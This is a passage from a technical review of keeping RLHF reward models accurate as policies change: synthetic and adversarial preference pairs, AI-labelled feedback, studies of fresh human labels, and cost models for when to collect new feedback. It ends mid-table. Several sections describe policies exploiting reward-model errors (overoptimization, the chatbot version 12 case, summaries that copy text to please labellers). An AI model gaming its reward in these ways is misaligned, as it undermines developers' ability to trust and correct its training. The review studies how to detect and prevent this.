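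A policy in training could produce either kind of change, and Wu and Choudhury tested only fixed sets of text. If current responses are longer than the old ones, DIAL's training tends to remove information about length from the representation. That would help if the policy is padding its answers but hurt if people value the extra detail, and a developer can't tell which is true from unlabelled responses. The critic also compares whole collections of text, so the network could reduce the difference it measures by matching good old responses with bad new ones. A developer who monitors distance in this representation to detect shift would also lose that signal, because the training deliberately moves new responses closer to old ones.

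### Treating agreement as a label

A program can also generate preference pairs from the policy's own responses. Lang, Huang and Li (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*, trained a reward model and a policy in the usual way, then sampled ten responses to each prompt from the policy. A smaller language model grouped the responses by meaning. If the largest group contained at least half the responses, its highest-scoring member became the preferred response and a random response from another group became the rejected one. They retrained the reward model on both the human and synthetic pairs, then trained a new policy from the SFT model.

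On 805 instructions, the policy's win rate against an older OpenAI model rose from 55.1% to 57.4% when people judged the responses. It rose from 46.8% to 50.2% in a parallel experiment where language models supplied the preferences and judged the responses. These gains are small enough that chance could explain them. A variant that used the unlabelled responses only to shape the reward model's representation reached a smaller 56.5% with human judges.

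The synthetic labels were weak, matching the simulated annotator only 59% of the time. The preferred responses averaged 510 characters and the rejected ones 449, which could reinforce the policy's tendency to write longer answers. If the policy makes the same mistake in most of its responses, the synthetic labels will also favour that mistake.

The grouping step discards the prompts where people's tastes matter most. For example, it discarded a question about which fruit to add to a salad, which had a confidence of 0.2, but kept a request to summarise a news article in a tweet, which had a confidence of 0.9.

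Ackermann and colleagues reimplemented the method from the paper and found that it did worse than PPO in three of four comparisons. On summaries with Pythia 1B, it averaged 57.1%, compared with 62.9% for PPO, and its results varied widely between seeds.

### Searching for responses that the reward model overrates

In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) look for the reward model's errors before policy training exploits them. They train a separate language model to write responses that the target reward model scores highly and a second reward model scores very low. They keep only responses on which the two reward models disagree far more than on ordinary SFT responses.

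Each of these unusual responses becomes the rejected response in a new pair. The preferred response is an SFT response to the same prompt with an above-average score. No human labels the pairs, so the labels are right only if the unusual response is worse. To check this, four annotators compared about 50 pairs for each of three large public reward models. In 79% to 100% of cases, they agreed that the reward model had given the higher score to the worse response. Some of the worse responses had no punctuation or contained nonsense in the middle of a long answer.

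The rule depends on extreme disagreement. The correlation between disagreement and true quality was −0.70 among responses from the adversarial model but only −0.05 among ordinary SFT responses. This may help explain why penalising disagreement during policy training helped little in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, even though very high disagreement can identify bad responses.

Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 such pairs to the human data and retrained the reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the search could no longer reliably find errors. Policies trained against the new reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as with standard training. In the test with a gold reward model, their best quality was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was that quality began to decline later. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the policy worse, perhaps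 because the examples were too similar. The procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for standard training.

The search can't find errors that both reward models share. It also never produces an unusual response labelled as good, so it can teach the reward model what to avoid but not which new behaviour deserves a high score.

### Labels written by language models

A developer can also have a general language model compare the current responses, a practice known as reinforcement learning from AI feedback. Unlike reweighting, this adds labels for new behaviour. But the labelling model may also be unreliable on responses unlike its own training data.

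Bukharin and colleagues had people and language models judge the adversarial pairs. The table shows how often each judge agreed that the reward model had preferred the worse response.

| Reward model | People | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 3 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 76% | 82% |

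For the middle reward model, labels from Llama would have missed most of the errors that people saw. The judge and the reward model come from the same family, so they may miss the same errors. Some of the gap could also come from inconsistent verdicts, because a language model's verdict counted only if it stayed the same when the two responses swapped places. Judges can also report more errors than people do. When a program replaced words with synonyms to mislead the Skywork model, DeepSeek-R1 reported an error in 56% of pairs, while people reported one in only 20%.

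Labels from a weak model can be worse than no new labels. Lang and colleagues had their 7-billion-parameter policy label pairs of its own responses, and the labels were 52% accurate. Training with them gave a win rate of 46.0%, slightly below the 46.8% of plain PPO.

Testing a policy with the same model that supplied the training labels can hide that model's errors. Ackermann and colleagues repeated their summary experiment with GPT-4.1 nano as both labeller and judge, and the win rate rose from 57.0% with PPO to 70.4% after three rounds. Some of that gain may come from the policy learning to exploit GPT-4.1 nano's errors, so people still need to label some of the same pairs.

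### Behaviour that no old pair contains

Reweighting can only increase the influence of existing judgements. Suppose the SFT model ends an answer with a question to the user once in a million responses, and the trained policy does so half the time. A dataset of 278,496 pairs contains about 557,000 responses, so there is a 57% chance that none of them ends this way. The policy is 500,000 times as likely as the SFT model to write such an ending, so if exactly one response in the dataset has one, unflattened weights would let one person's judgement of that response determine how the reward model treats these endings.

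If none of the old labels covers answers that include the question, those labels can't show whether people find it helpful or tiresome. The policy's unlabelled responses are the same in both cases. Any method that uses only these two sources will produce the same reward model either way, and it will be wrong in one of the cases. A language-model judge may guess correctly from what it learned elsewhere, but only people can confirm the guess. If 70% of people prefer answers without the question, about 37 comparisons would give an 80% chance of detecting that preference, at a 5% false alarm rate.

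## What has collecting fresh human feedback achieved?

Researchers have been asking people to judge the output of a changing policy since at least 2017, and this has usually worked better than collecting labels only at the start. It's hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the labels being fresh, because most projects also collected more labels, improved their training settings or changed labellers.

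### Why fresh responses should help

The theoretical case rests on coverage, which describes how well the labelled data represent the responses the policy now writes. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) analyses preference fine-tuning in these terms. Let μ be the distribution of the labelled responses, π the current policy, and e the reward model's error on a response, ignoring the free offset for each prompt. Then

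average of e² over π ≤ C · average of e² over μ

where C is the largest value of π(y | x) / μ(y | x). The bound holds because reweighting the labelled responses to match the policy never multiplies any of them by more than C.

If the policy ends half its responses with a question that the SFT model would add once in a million responses, as in the earlier example, C is at least 500,000. A small error on the labelled data then guarantees almost nothing about the error on the policy's responses. But if a share s of the labelled responses comes from the current policy, C can't exceed 1/s. If that share is a third, the average squared error on the policy's responses is at most three times the average on the labelled data. This guarantee no longer applies once further training changes the policy, so developers have to collect fresh feedback again.

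In the toy case, the reward model with an x² term had a typical error of 1.6 at x = 2 after 100 noisy ratings at x values between 0 and 0.5. Ten more ratings at x = 2 reduced that error to about 0.03. They also reduced the error at x = 1, where the best response is, from about 0.30 to 0.03.

A linear reward model can't benefit from new ratings in the same way. If half the ratings come from responses between 0 and 0.5 and half from responses between 1.5 and 2, the best-fitting line is flat and gives every response the same score. New ratings help only if the reward model is flexible enough to fit the old and new responses together.

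### Old and fresh labels in equal numbers

Three projects come close to isolating the effect of fresh labels because they compared reward models trained on roughly equal numbers of labels. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike et al., 2017) compared labels collected throughout training with labels collected only at the start. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) made the same comparison with GPT-2. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) compared labels on an early assistant's responses with a mixture that included labels on later responses.

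| Experiment | Labels per side | Labeller | Result with fresher labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, simulated robots | 700 | Program | Better overall |
| Christiano and colleagues, Atari games | 5,500 (5,000 for start only) | Program | Better overall |
| Ziegler and colleagues, writing style | 5,000 | People | Won 50% and 52% |
| Ziegler and colleagues, summaries | 60,000 | People | Won 64% and 65% |
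| Bai and colleagues, helpfulness | About 44,000 | People | Clearly preferred |

In the robot and Atari experiments, the labels came from a program that compared pairs of short clips using the task's true reward. Under the normal schedule, the agent requested labels throughout training, but less and less often. The Atari reward model trained on only the latest 3,000 labels, so that new ones would carry enough weight. Agents whose labels were all collected at the start of training did poorly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies.

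This is strong evidence that old labels can fail, but it's an extreme case. The early clips showed an untrained agent, which rarely does anything a skilled player would do. An SFT model can already write sensible answers, so labels on its responses should stay useful for longer.

In the continuous version of the GPT-2 experiments, human labellers chose the best of four samples from the current policy, and the team retrained the reward model 19 times as labels arrived. Training paused whenever the labellers fell behind. Fresh labels made almost no difference when the policy had to continue a story in a happy or vividly descriptive style. These tasks needed few labels of any kind, since policies trained with 5,000 labels did about as well as those trained with 20,000.

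On summaries, the policy trained with fresh labels won 14 or 15 points more often than an even split on both Reddit posts and news articles. (The paper's introduction gives a 71% win rate for Reddit, but its results table gives 64%.) Each comparison used 1,024 articles, so sampling error is only about 1.6 percentage points. Variation between training runs is a bigger concern. On Reddit posts, a policy trained with 60,000 fresh labels won only 40% of the time against one trained with 30,000. More labels shouldn't make a policy worse, so differences between runs may be 10 points or more. The advantage of fresh labels is probably real because it appeared on both datasets, but its size is uncertain.

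Bai and colleagues collected helpfulness comparisons in three stages. The first 44,000 were between responses from a language model that hadn't yet been trained on human preferences. Another 52,000 used responses selected by best-of-N sampling, usually from 16 candidates. The last 22,000 used responses from policies trained with reinforcement learning, which the team replaced roughly weekly for about five weeks. Reinforcement learning makes a policy's responses less varied, so the team had labellers talk to several versions at once.

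Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policies trained on data from all three stages to those trained on data from the first two. But the newer policies had about 20% more data and better training settings, so the team ran a controlled experiment. It trained one reward model on the 44,000 early comparisons and another on about 15,000 comparisons from each stage. The settings were the same, and crowdworkers again clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixture.

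This is the best evidence that fresh human labels improve a modern assistant, although the two policies differed in other ways too. The crowdworkers changed during the project, and Bai and colleagues thought their quality had probably improved, so the later labels may have been better as well as fresher. Each policy also trained on prompts from its own comparison data, so the prompts differed. And since a third of the mixture came from best-of-N sampling, one later round of labels on better responses might have worked as well as weekly updates.

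The fresh labels didn't make the reward model fully reliable. Policies improved a lot during the later training runs, but crowdworkers' preferences still didn't match the reward model's predictions.

### Continuous collection or batches

Continuous collection keeps the labels as close as possible to the current policy, but Ziegler and colleagues advised against it after trying it. Labelling, reward model training and policy training ran together, so a bug in one stopped everything. Quality control was also harder because, by the time the labelling company identified a poor labeller, the reward model might already have been trained on that person's labels.

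Ziegler and colleagues recommended collecting labels in batches instead. The developer collects labels on one policy's outputs, trains a reward model, freezes it while training the next policy, and then collects labels on that policy's outputs. The labels become somewhat out of date during each round, but the developer has time to check them. Ziegler and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which batched and continuous collection performed similarly in simulation on a simple dialogue task.

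Stiennon and colleagues collected feedback in batches for their later work on summaries. Their labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. In their earlier project, which collected feedback continuously, labellers agreed with researchers on only 46% of Reddit comparisons, while researchers agreed with each other on about 60%. The percentages aren't directly comparable across projects, because the earlier comparisons were among four summaries instead of two. But labellers agreed with researchers less often than researchers agreed with each other in the earlier project, and at least as often in the later one. Batches may not explain all of the improvement, because the team also gave labellers detailed instructions, regular feedback and a shared chat room.

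The batch project trained four generations of reward models, on about 10,800, 41,900, 47,100 and 64,700 comparisons. Labellers liked the summaries more as the policy began to optimise the third-generation reward model, but under strong optimisation the model's scores ran opposite to their preferences. Nearly half of the 17,600 comparisons added for the fourth generation were between two summaries from the same policy, which was one of two trained against the third-generation model. The new labels therefore covered the kind of summary that the old reward model had encouraged.

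We can't tell from this sequence how much those labels helped, because later reward models also had better settings and cleaner data. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.1 points, so the increase from 47,100 to 64,700 should add only about half a point on familiar summaries. Any larger gain on the optimised policy's summaries would have to come from something other than the number of comparisons.

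### Larger programmes and smaller differences

Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) describes collecting feedback on a much larger scale, with 14 weekly batches and over a million comparisons. Later batches were generally larger because Meta had hired more annotators and they had become more efficient. Meta also used newer versions of the chat model to write the responses. Over time, annotators more often rated the two responses as nearly equal and less often rated one as significantly better.

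Smaller differences make each comparison less informative. The 70% preference in the earlier example takes about 37 comparisons to detect, but a 60% preference takes about 150. A team that keeps improving its policy may need more labels per round to learn as much as before.

Harder pairs also make accuracy a misleading measure of progress. Bai and colleagues' final reward model scored 74% on held-out pairs from the first stage, 70% on the second and 67% on the third. They had trained it on data from all three stages, so the decline mainly reflects how hard it is to choose between good responses.

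*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of Meta's social chatbots, developed from January 2024 to April 2025. For each version, annotators compared responses in conversations from internal testing and, after launch, from real users. The team retrained reward models on the updated data and used them to train the next version.

Before the public launch, people preferred each new version to the last only 50.2% to 52.5% of the time. These small gains added up to a rise in the win rate against GPT-4o from 37.4% for the third version to 46.2% for the seventh. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that rise corresponds to each version winning about 52% of comparisons with the one before. The reward models overestimated the gains, predicting that people would prefer the new version 53.6% to 57.6% of the time.

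After launch, seven of the eight new versions increased user engagement in week-long randomised tests. Users who chatted with the exception, version 12, engaged 2.9% less. The reward models had scored its responses higher than the previous version's on 70.7% of prompts from real users, a larger share than for any successful version, but on only 43.7% of prompts from internal testing. Nie and colleagues concluded that policy training had pushed version 12 towards responses that the reward model scored unreliably.

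Regular human feedback therefore didn't prevent overoptimization within a round. The team began treating a large gap between the two win rates as a warning. They aimed for a reward model win rate of 60% and kept it below 65%. The next three versions followed this rule and increased engagement again. The exact limit is only a rule of thumb, because it is based on one failure and three successes.

These tests evaluate whole releases, and Nie and colleagues also changed their training methods and data filters over time, so the results don't isolate the effect of fresh labels. Engagement is a questionable measure of quality too, because a reply can keep someone chatting even if they wouldn't judge it to be better.

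Their work does show another way chat data can become stale. A prompt in the middle of a conversation includes the chatbot's earlier replies, so changing the policy changes the prompts too. The team applied training only to the final reply in each stored conversation, and found it important to use conversations with recent versions of the chatbot.

### Fresh responses without fresh human labels

Many studies of "online" training collect new responses but no new human judgements. In *RLHF Workflow*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) explain that open-source teams usually can't afford to collect human feedback during training. They trained a preference model on public datasets and used its predictions in place of human judgements.

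*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) tested a similar method, using a 13-billion-parameter reward model to label responses over three rounds. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) also used a preference model to label responses over three rounds. Its online policy beat the policies trained in a single offline round. Despite the titles, none of the new labels in these experiments came from people.

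*Aligning Large Language Models with Implicit Preferences from User-Generated Content* (2025) offers a useful comparison of offline and online training because it used the same 60,000 instructions for both. In the offline version, the policy answered all the instructions before training. In the online version, the researchers split them into three sets and sampled each set's responses from the latest policy. A reward model scored the responses in both cases. The online policy's length-adjusted win rate was 37.5%, only 1.6 points higher than the offline policy's 35.9%, and the online policy's answers also became much longer.

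With a fixed labelling model, the possible error has two parts:

distance from people ≤ distance from the labelling model + labelling model's distance from people

Here "distance" means the average absolute difference in reward on the current policy's responses, after removing the free offsets. Labelling fresh responses reduces the first part, because the trained reward model learns to match the labelling model on the responses the policy now produces. It does not reduce the second part, which may grow as the policy moves away from the labelling model's training data. If the labelling model overrates long answers, each round can make the policy's answers longer. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* left addressing this kind of length bias to future work.

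These studies therefore support the coverage argument for fresh responses, but they are weak evidence about fresh human feedback. The simulated robots and Atari games are a special case because a program labelled their clips using the task's true reward, so the second part of the error was zero.

### When new labels teach the wrong lesson

Fresh labels can also make a policy better at satisfying labellers without improving its output. In Ziegler and colleagues' summarization experiments, the policy trained with fresh labels copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Labellers preferred its summaries to the human-written references in 96% of Reddit comparisons and 84% of news comparisons, but they liked a simple program that copied the first three sentences even more.

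The instructions asked for accurate summaries, and copying kept them accurate. But Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers were checking for copied text because it was quick. Continuous collection made this hard to notice, and each new set of labels could reinforce the copying. More frequent collection would not have helped unless someone corrected how the labellers judged.

Labellers' standards can also change between rounds. To check for this, Stiennon and colleagues had labellers compare summaries from the SFT model with the human-written references in most batches. If labellers began to prefer either more often, their standards had probably shifted. The preference rate stayed roughly constant, so the new labels were reasonably comparable with the old ones.

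Even careful labels may leave out the behaviour a developer wants to encourage. For their harmlessness data, Bai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to provoke the assistant and choose the more harmful response. The conversation then continued from that response, so the data contained few good replies to harmful requests beyond the first turn. The reward model learned what to avoid, and some early policies recommended therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. Collecting more labels in the same way would have left the same gap. Bai and colleagues planned instead to have crowdworkers choose the best response, so that the reward model could learn to recognise replies that explain why a request is harmful.

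## When is a new round of feedback worth its cost?

New labels usually improve a reward model, but a round is worth collecting only if the harm it prevents outweighs the expense, delay and risk. The developer has to pay for collecting and checking labels, retraining the reward model and the policy, and testing both before release. Until the new reward model is ready, the old one keeps making errors, which could lead to a wasted training run, lost customers or unsafe answers. The new reward model might also be worse than the old one.

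Labels usually cost much more than retraining the reward model. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) cites an estimate of $0.50 to $1.00 for a human label, so 10,000 labels would cost $5,000 to $10,000. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on 10,000 examples took about an hour on a processor rented at $1.75 an hour. Reinforcement learning needs far more computing than this fine-tuning, and testing a new policy takes staff time.

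### The price of a comparison

Simple comparisons are cheap. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), crowd workers earning $18 an hour supplied 2,000 comparisons and 4,000 ratings for $1,000, or about 17 cents per judgement. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that each pair cost $0.10 to $0.70 and took 10 seconds to 5 minutes. *HRLAIF* (2024) puts the price of having three annotators label a pair at ¥6.3, less than $1. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimates that comparing two summaries through a commercial service cost $0.67, about ten times as much as using GPT-4 at the time. That estimate excludes the cost of training the annotators.

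Harder material takes longer to annotate. The annotators in *MM-RLHF* (2025) averaged more than 8 minutes per question on one set of image tasks. In *ExpertQA* (2023), specialists took 13.8 minutes to judge an answer and its supporting evidence. They earned $15 an hour, but experts on AI projects can now earn far more. The average is $111 an hour at Mercor, which supplies experts to AI developers, compared with $31 for AI trainers in general, according to the Swedish news report *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* (Dagens PS). Recruiters have advertised $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

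The table combines these rates with plausible times per pair. The expert rows use the time from *ExpertQA*, although judging one answer is a different task from comparing two.

| Labeller | Hourly pay | Minutes per pair | 360-pair audit | 5,000-pair round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd worker, easy pairs | $18 | 0.5 | $54 | $750 |
| Average AI trainer, long answers | $31 | 10 | $1,860 | $25,800 |
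| Average Mercor expert | $111 | 13.8 | $9,200 | $128,000 |
| Civil rights attorney | $400 | 13.8 | $33,200 | $461,000 |

These figures cover only the workers' pay. Mercor pays its workers over $4 million a day and has gross revenue of about $2 billion a year, which suggests developers pay roughly a third more than workers receive.

The examples below assume a price of $5 per pair. A round of 5,000 pairs then costs $25,000, and another $10,000 for checking, retraining and testing brings the total to $35,000. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week, so a similar team would need about two weeks. Experts may take longer to find. Mercor's chief executive says demand is three to four times what the company can supply.

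### How often to collect on a fixed schedule

Suppose a new round fully restores the reward model, and the weekly loss from its errors then grows by g dollars each week. After t weeks the developer is losing gt dollars a week, so the total loss over an interval of T weeks is gT²/2. If a round costs C, then

average weekly cost = C/T + gT/2

A longer interval spreads the cost of the round over more weeks but lets the errors get worse. The two effects balance when C/T² = g/2, which gives

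T = √(2C/g)

With C = $35,000 and g = $2,000 a week per week, the best interval is √35 (about 6) weeks, and the average cost is about $11,800 a week.

The schedule doesn't have to be exact, because collecting twice or half as often as the formula recommends raises the average cost by only 25%. Because the formula takes a square root, the developer would have to misjudge g by a factor of four to make an error that large. The developer can estimate g roughly from two audits. If errors cost almost nothing just after a round and $12,000 a week six weeks later, g is about $2,000.

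Labels also take time to reach the reward model. With a two-week delay, the reward model is always two weeks further out of date, which adds 2g, or $4,000, to the average weekly cost. This amount doesn't depend on T, so the best interval stays the same. Cutting the delay to one week would save $2,000 a week, or about $12,000 per round.

The formula assumes the loss grows steadily. If a product launch suddenly brings in a new kind of prompt, the problem will last three weeks on average before the next round of a six-week schedule starts.

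### What other models show about schedules and triggers

A developer can collect new feedback when a detector finds a change in the inputs or an audit finds that accuracy has fallen, rather than on a fixed schedule. Most evidence about this choice comes from ordinary prediction models, such as classifiers for electricity prices or flight delays.

Drift detectors tend not to account for the cost of retraining. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Mahadevan and Mathioudakis, 2023) weighs that cost against the extra errors from keeping an old model. On electricity data, the best plan in hindsight retrained an average of 2.4 times over the range of costs tested. ADWIN, a standard detector that compares older and newer data in a sliding window, triggered 20 retrains, and its total cost was nearly four times the optimum. A rule that retrained when the estimated loss passed a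 threshold also retrained about 2.4 times, and its total cost was only 8% above the optimum. It was less accurate than ADWIN (68% compared with 72%), but ADWIN's extra accuracy didn't justify the cost of its additional retrains.

Mahadevan and Mathioudakis also point out that a change matters only if it affects the answers to questions people ask. If a property firm's customers ask only about mansions, the firm doesn't need to retrain its model when the prices of studio apartments change. Similarly, a reward model that has become unreliable on poetry does little harm if the policy only writes code.

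Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, express the decision with one ratio:

α = c / (eN)

The ratio α is c/(eN), where c is the cost of a retrain, e is the cost of one error, and N is the number of predictions in a period. Suppose a reward model ranks 50,000 pairs a week and each mistake costs $2. Then eN is $100,000, and a $35,000 feedback round has an α of 0.35. A 6-point fall in accuracy costs $6,000 a week, so a round that reverses it pays for itself in about six weeks.

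In Regol and colleagues' electricity experiment, the best plan never retrained when the retraining cost was high (α = 0.9) and retrained 5.6 times on average when it was low (α = 0.1). At its usual 5% setting, ADWIN averaged one retrain in both cases, which was too many at the high cost and too few at the low one. Their own method uses a few past periods to forecast the errors of current and future models, then compares the likely total costs of retraining and waiting. It averaged 0.1 retrains at the high cost and 2.5 at the low one. Across the range of retraining costs, it had the lowest total cost on six of seven datasets.

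They also proved a limit on how many retrains the best plan can contain:

number of retrains ≤ H − √(α/L)

H is the number of periods in the plan, and L is the most that training on one more period of data can change the error rate. With H = 10, α = 0.9 and L = 0.01, α exceeds the limit of about 0.5, so the developer should never retrain. The schedule formula leads to the same conclusion, because in these units it gives an interval of √(2α/L), or about 13 periods, which is longer than the plan.

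Retraining on a fixed schedule can still beat retraining in response to a trigger. Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, compared the two over 3,933 simulated runs, each with a limited number of retrains. The table shows accuracy after the data began to change, for models that did not learn between retrains.

| Rule | Sudden change | Gradual change | Recurring change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
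| Error above a threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never retrain | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

Noise set off the threshold rule, which used most of its retrains before anything had changed. ADWIN often missed gradual change and left most of its retrains unused. The triggers did better when the data kept switching between two states, but that advantage could be due to chance. A schedule also fails when a retrain takes longer than the interval between retrains, because every other one gets skipped. A developer who needs seven weeks to collect a round of feedback can't collect one every six weeks.

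Dasari's experiments used a simple linear classifier and supplied the true answer after every prediction for free. When the model also learned from each answer as it arrived, no retraining rule made a practical difference. A reward model's developer has to pay for every answer, so these results are weak evidence about whether a paid audit is worth its price. They do show that a badly tuned retraining trigger can perform worse than retraining on a fixed schedule.

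### Using a detector to decide how much to audit

A detector can show when an audit may be needed. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review, notes that a change in a model's predictions doesn't by itself show that the model performs worse, but can be a reason to buy more labels. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (2026) cites several versions of this idea, including a 2018 method that screens unlabelled data and then uses labels to verify the result.

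*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that increases the size of a random audit when signals that need no labels suggest a change. The audit gives an upper bound on the current error rate. If the bound is below a chosen limit, the model keeps running, perhaps with corrections that take few resources. Otherwise, the system hands cases to people and prepares to retrain the model or restore an earlier one. On two image datasets and a simulated stream, the system kept the error rate below the limit almost all the time at moderate cost.

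This system switches to people when an upper bound on the error rate exceeds the limit. It is therefore more cautious than the sequential test of Podkopaev and Ramdas, which raises an alarm only when a lower bound exceeds the limit. Suppose the limit is 34% and an audit of 360 pairs finds an error rate of 31%. A simple 95% upper bound is about 35%, so this system switches to people. The matching lower bound is about 27%, so the sequential test raises no alarm. Using the upper bound makes sense where an undetected fault could do serious harm, but it will interrupt many reward models that are working well.

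### A worked decision

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that the reward model has a serious fault. Leaving the fault in place would cost $100,000, and a $35,000 round of feedback would fully repair it. Always collecting feedback costs $35,000, while never collecting it costs $30,000 on average (30% of $100,000).

The developer could first spend $1,800 on an audit of 360 pairs, which has an 80% chance of detecting the fault and a 5% chance of a false alarm. Collecting only after an alarm has an expected cost of

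1,800 + 0.3 × (0.8 × 35,000 + 0.2 × 100,000) + 0.7 × 0.05 × 35,000 ≈ $17,400

The audit saves more than $12,000 compared with the better of the other two plans. Doubling the audit to 720 pairs would raise the chance of detecting the fault to about 97% and lower the expected cost to about $16,000.

The choice depends on how likely a fault is:

| Probability of a fault | Never collect | Always collect | Collect after an audit alarm |
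|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $5,000 | $35,000 | $5,900 |
| 10% | $10,000 | $35,000 | $8,200 |
| 30% | $30,000 | $35,000 | $17,400 |
| 50% | $50,000 | $35,000 | $26,700 |
| 70% | $70,000 | $35,000 | $35,900 |

The audit is the cheapest plan when the probability is between about 7% and 68%. This range is wide, so a rough guess is usually enough. Below 7%, neither the audit nor new feedback is worth buying. Above 68%, the developer should skip the audit and start collecting feedback.

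A detector costs almost nothing to run, but it also goes off when a change is harmless. Suppose it goes off in 80% of cases with a fault and 50% of cases without one. Collecting a round whenever it goes off costs about $26,700 on average, much more than using the audit. Auditing only after the detector goes off costs about $19,200 if the detector's mistakes are independent of the audit's. This is still more than auditing every time, because the extra missed faults cost more than the skipped audits save. If attorneys did the labelling, an audit would cost almost as much as the $35,000 round in this example, and using a detector to decide when to audit would make more sense.

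The assumption that a round fully repairs the fault favours collecting. If a round prevents only 70% of the loss, the audit plan costs about $24,600 and always collecting costs $44,000. If it prevents less than about 48%, never collecting is cheaper than auditing. Slow labelling can also reduce the share of the loss that a round prevents. If the $100,000 loss would build up evenly over ten weeks and the round takes three, $30,000 of it occurs before the new reward model is ready.

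### When the replacement is worse

A new reward model can be worse because the labels are poor, the labellers applied a different standard, or training runs vary by chance. This chance variation may explain why doubling the number of fresh labels once made Ziegler and colleagues' policy worse.

Software companies often guard against bad updates by trying a new version on a small share of users first. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) applies this practice to prediction models. Its system retrains only if a detector has found a change, enough labels are available and performance has fallen. If the detector has found a change but one of the other two conditions isn't met, the system alerts a person instead. Every new model has to pass a two-stage trial, and the system restores the old model if the new one fails.

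The full system beat a fixed schedule, detector-triggered retraining and doing nothing on four of 13 data streams, but only within certain ranges of retraining cost. When a retrain cost no more than a single error, removing the trial improved the result on 11 of the 13. A trial takes time and sometimes rejects a good model.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new reward model is worse than the old one and would cause a $50,000 loss. A $1,800 test that catches a worse model 80% of the time would save $4,000 on average. But if a false alarm makes the developer discard a good round of feedback that cost $35,000, a 5% false alarm rate adds about $1,600 to the average cost of testing, leaving a net benefit of only about $600. Retesting a model that fails before discarding anything would reduce the cost of false alarms. The test would also be far more valuable if a bad reward model could do greater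 harm.

### When the policy causes the drift

The cost ratio and the schedule formula still apply to a reward model, but the retraining studies assume that retraining a model doesn't affect the data it later receives, as with a model that forecasts electricity prices. Retraining a reward model changes what the policy learns to write, and so changes the responses the reward model scores next. The speed at which accuracy fell after the last round may therefore be a poor guide to how fast it will fall after the next one.

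The loss from delaying a round may not grow steadily, since a policy often improves for a while before overoptimization begins. During policy training, it therefore makes more sense to schedule rounds by how much the policy has changed than by how many weeks have passed. After deployment, scheduling by time is reasonable if the customers change but the policy doesn't.

The schedule formula has a version for distance. Suppose training improves the policy steadily, but errors in the reward model take away bd² dollars of that improvement once the policy has moved a distance d from the last labelled responses. This is the shape of the curve that fitted best-of-n sampling in Gao and colleagues' experiments. If each round resets d to zero, the cost per unit of distance is C/d + bd, which is lowest at

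d = √(C/b)

With C = $35,000 and b = $1,400, the developer should collect labels every 5 units. This extension is untested, and b would be hard to estimate before seeing at least one policy get worse. Nie and colleagues used a simpler rule with a similar purpose, keeping the reward model's predicted win rate below 65% for each new version of their chatbot.

Unlike the electricity forecaster, the developer can stop the drift by pausing policy training. If the developer holds the policy fixed during an audit, slow labelling delays training but doesn't allow further damage.

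### Alternatives to collecting

If an audit shows that the policy has started to get worse, the developer can stop training and use the audit to choose the best of several earlier saved versions. This gives up some possible improvement but needs no new training labels. A label-free signal may also help the developer decide when to stop, as the share of outliers did in an experiment by Miao and colleagues.

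After release, another option is to restore an earlier policy. Suppose the older policy is worth $20,000 less than the new one would be without its fault. In the worked decision, restoring it after an alarm instead of collecting a new round of feedback lowers the expected cost from about $17,400 to $13,300. But the reward model still has the same errors, and the next policy trained against it may exploit them again. Restoring an old policy a second time would then bring the total cost above that of the round that might have fixed the problem.

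Going back to an earlier policy works only if the policy caused the drift. If customers have started sending legal contracts, the earlier policy will receive them too, and if people's standards have changed, its answers will have to meet the new ones.

A developer can also keep the reward model in use and send only doubtful cases to people. This suits a deployed system or a data filter better than policy training, which produces too many responses. Leike and colleagues considered feedback on every interaction impractical for that reason. The value of this approach depends on the detector. In the earlier example, only 143 of the 618 pairs that the energy score flagged were unfamiliar. At $5 per pair, reviewing the flagged pairs would cost about $3,100, or nearly $22 for each unfamiliar pair found. The reward model would still score the 357 unfamiliar pairs that the detector missed. That may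 be acceptable for a few weeks while a new round is under way, but not where a single bad answer could do serious harm.

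## Which prompts and responses should people label?

A deployed policy can generate millions of responses in the time it takes people to compare a few thousand. A developer can choose those few thousand at random or use active learning, in which a program picks the items whose labels are likely to improve the reward model the most. Because people label pairs, the developer has to choose both the prompts and the two responses to show for each.

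### Four ways to choose

| Selection | Finds | Misses |
|---|---|---|
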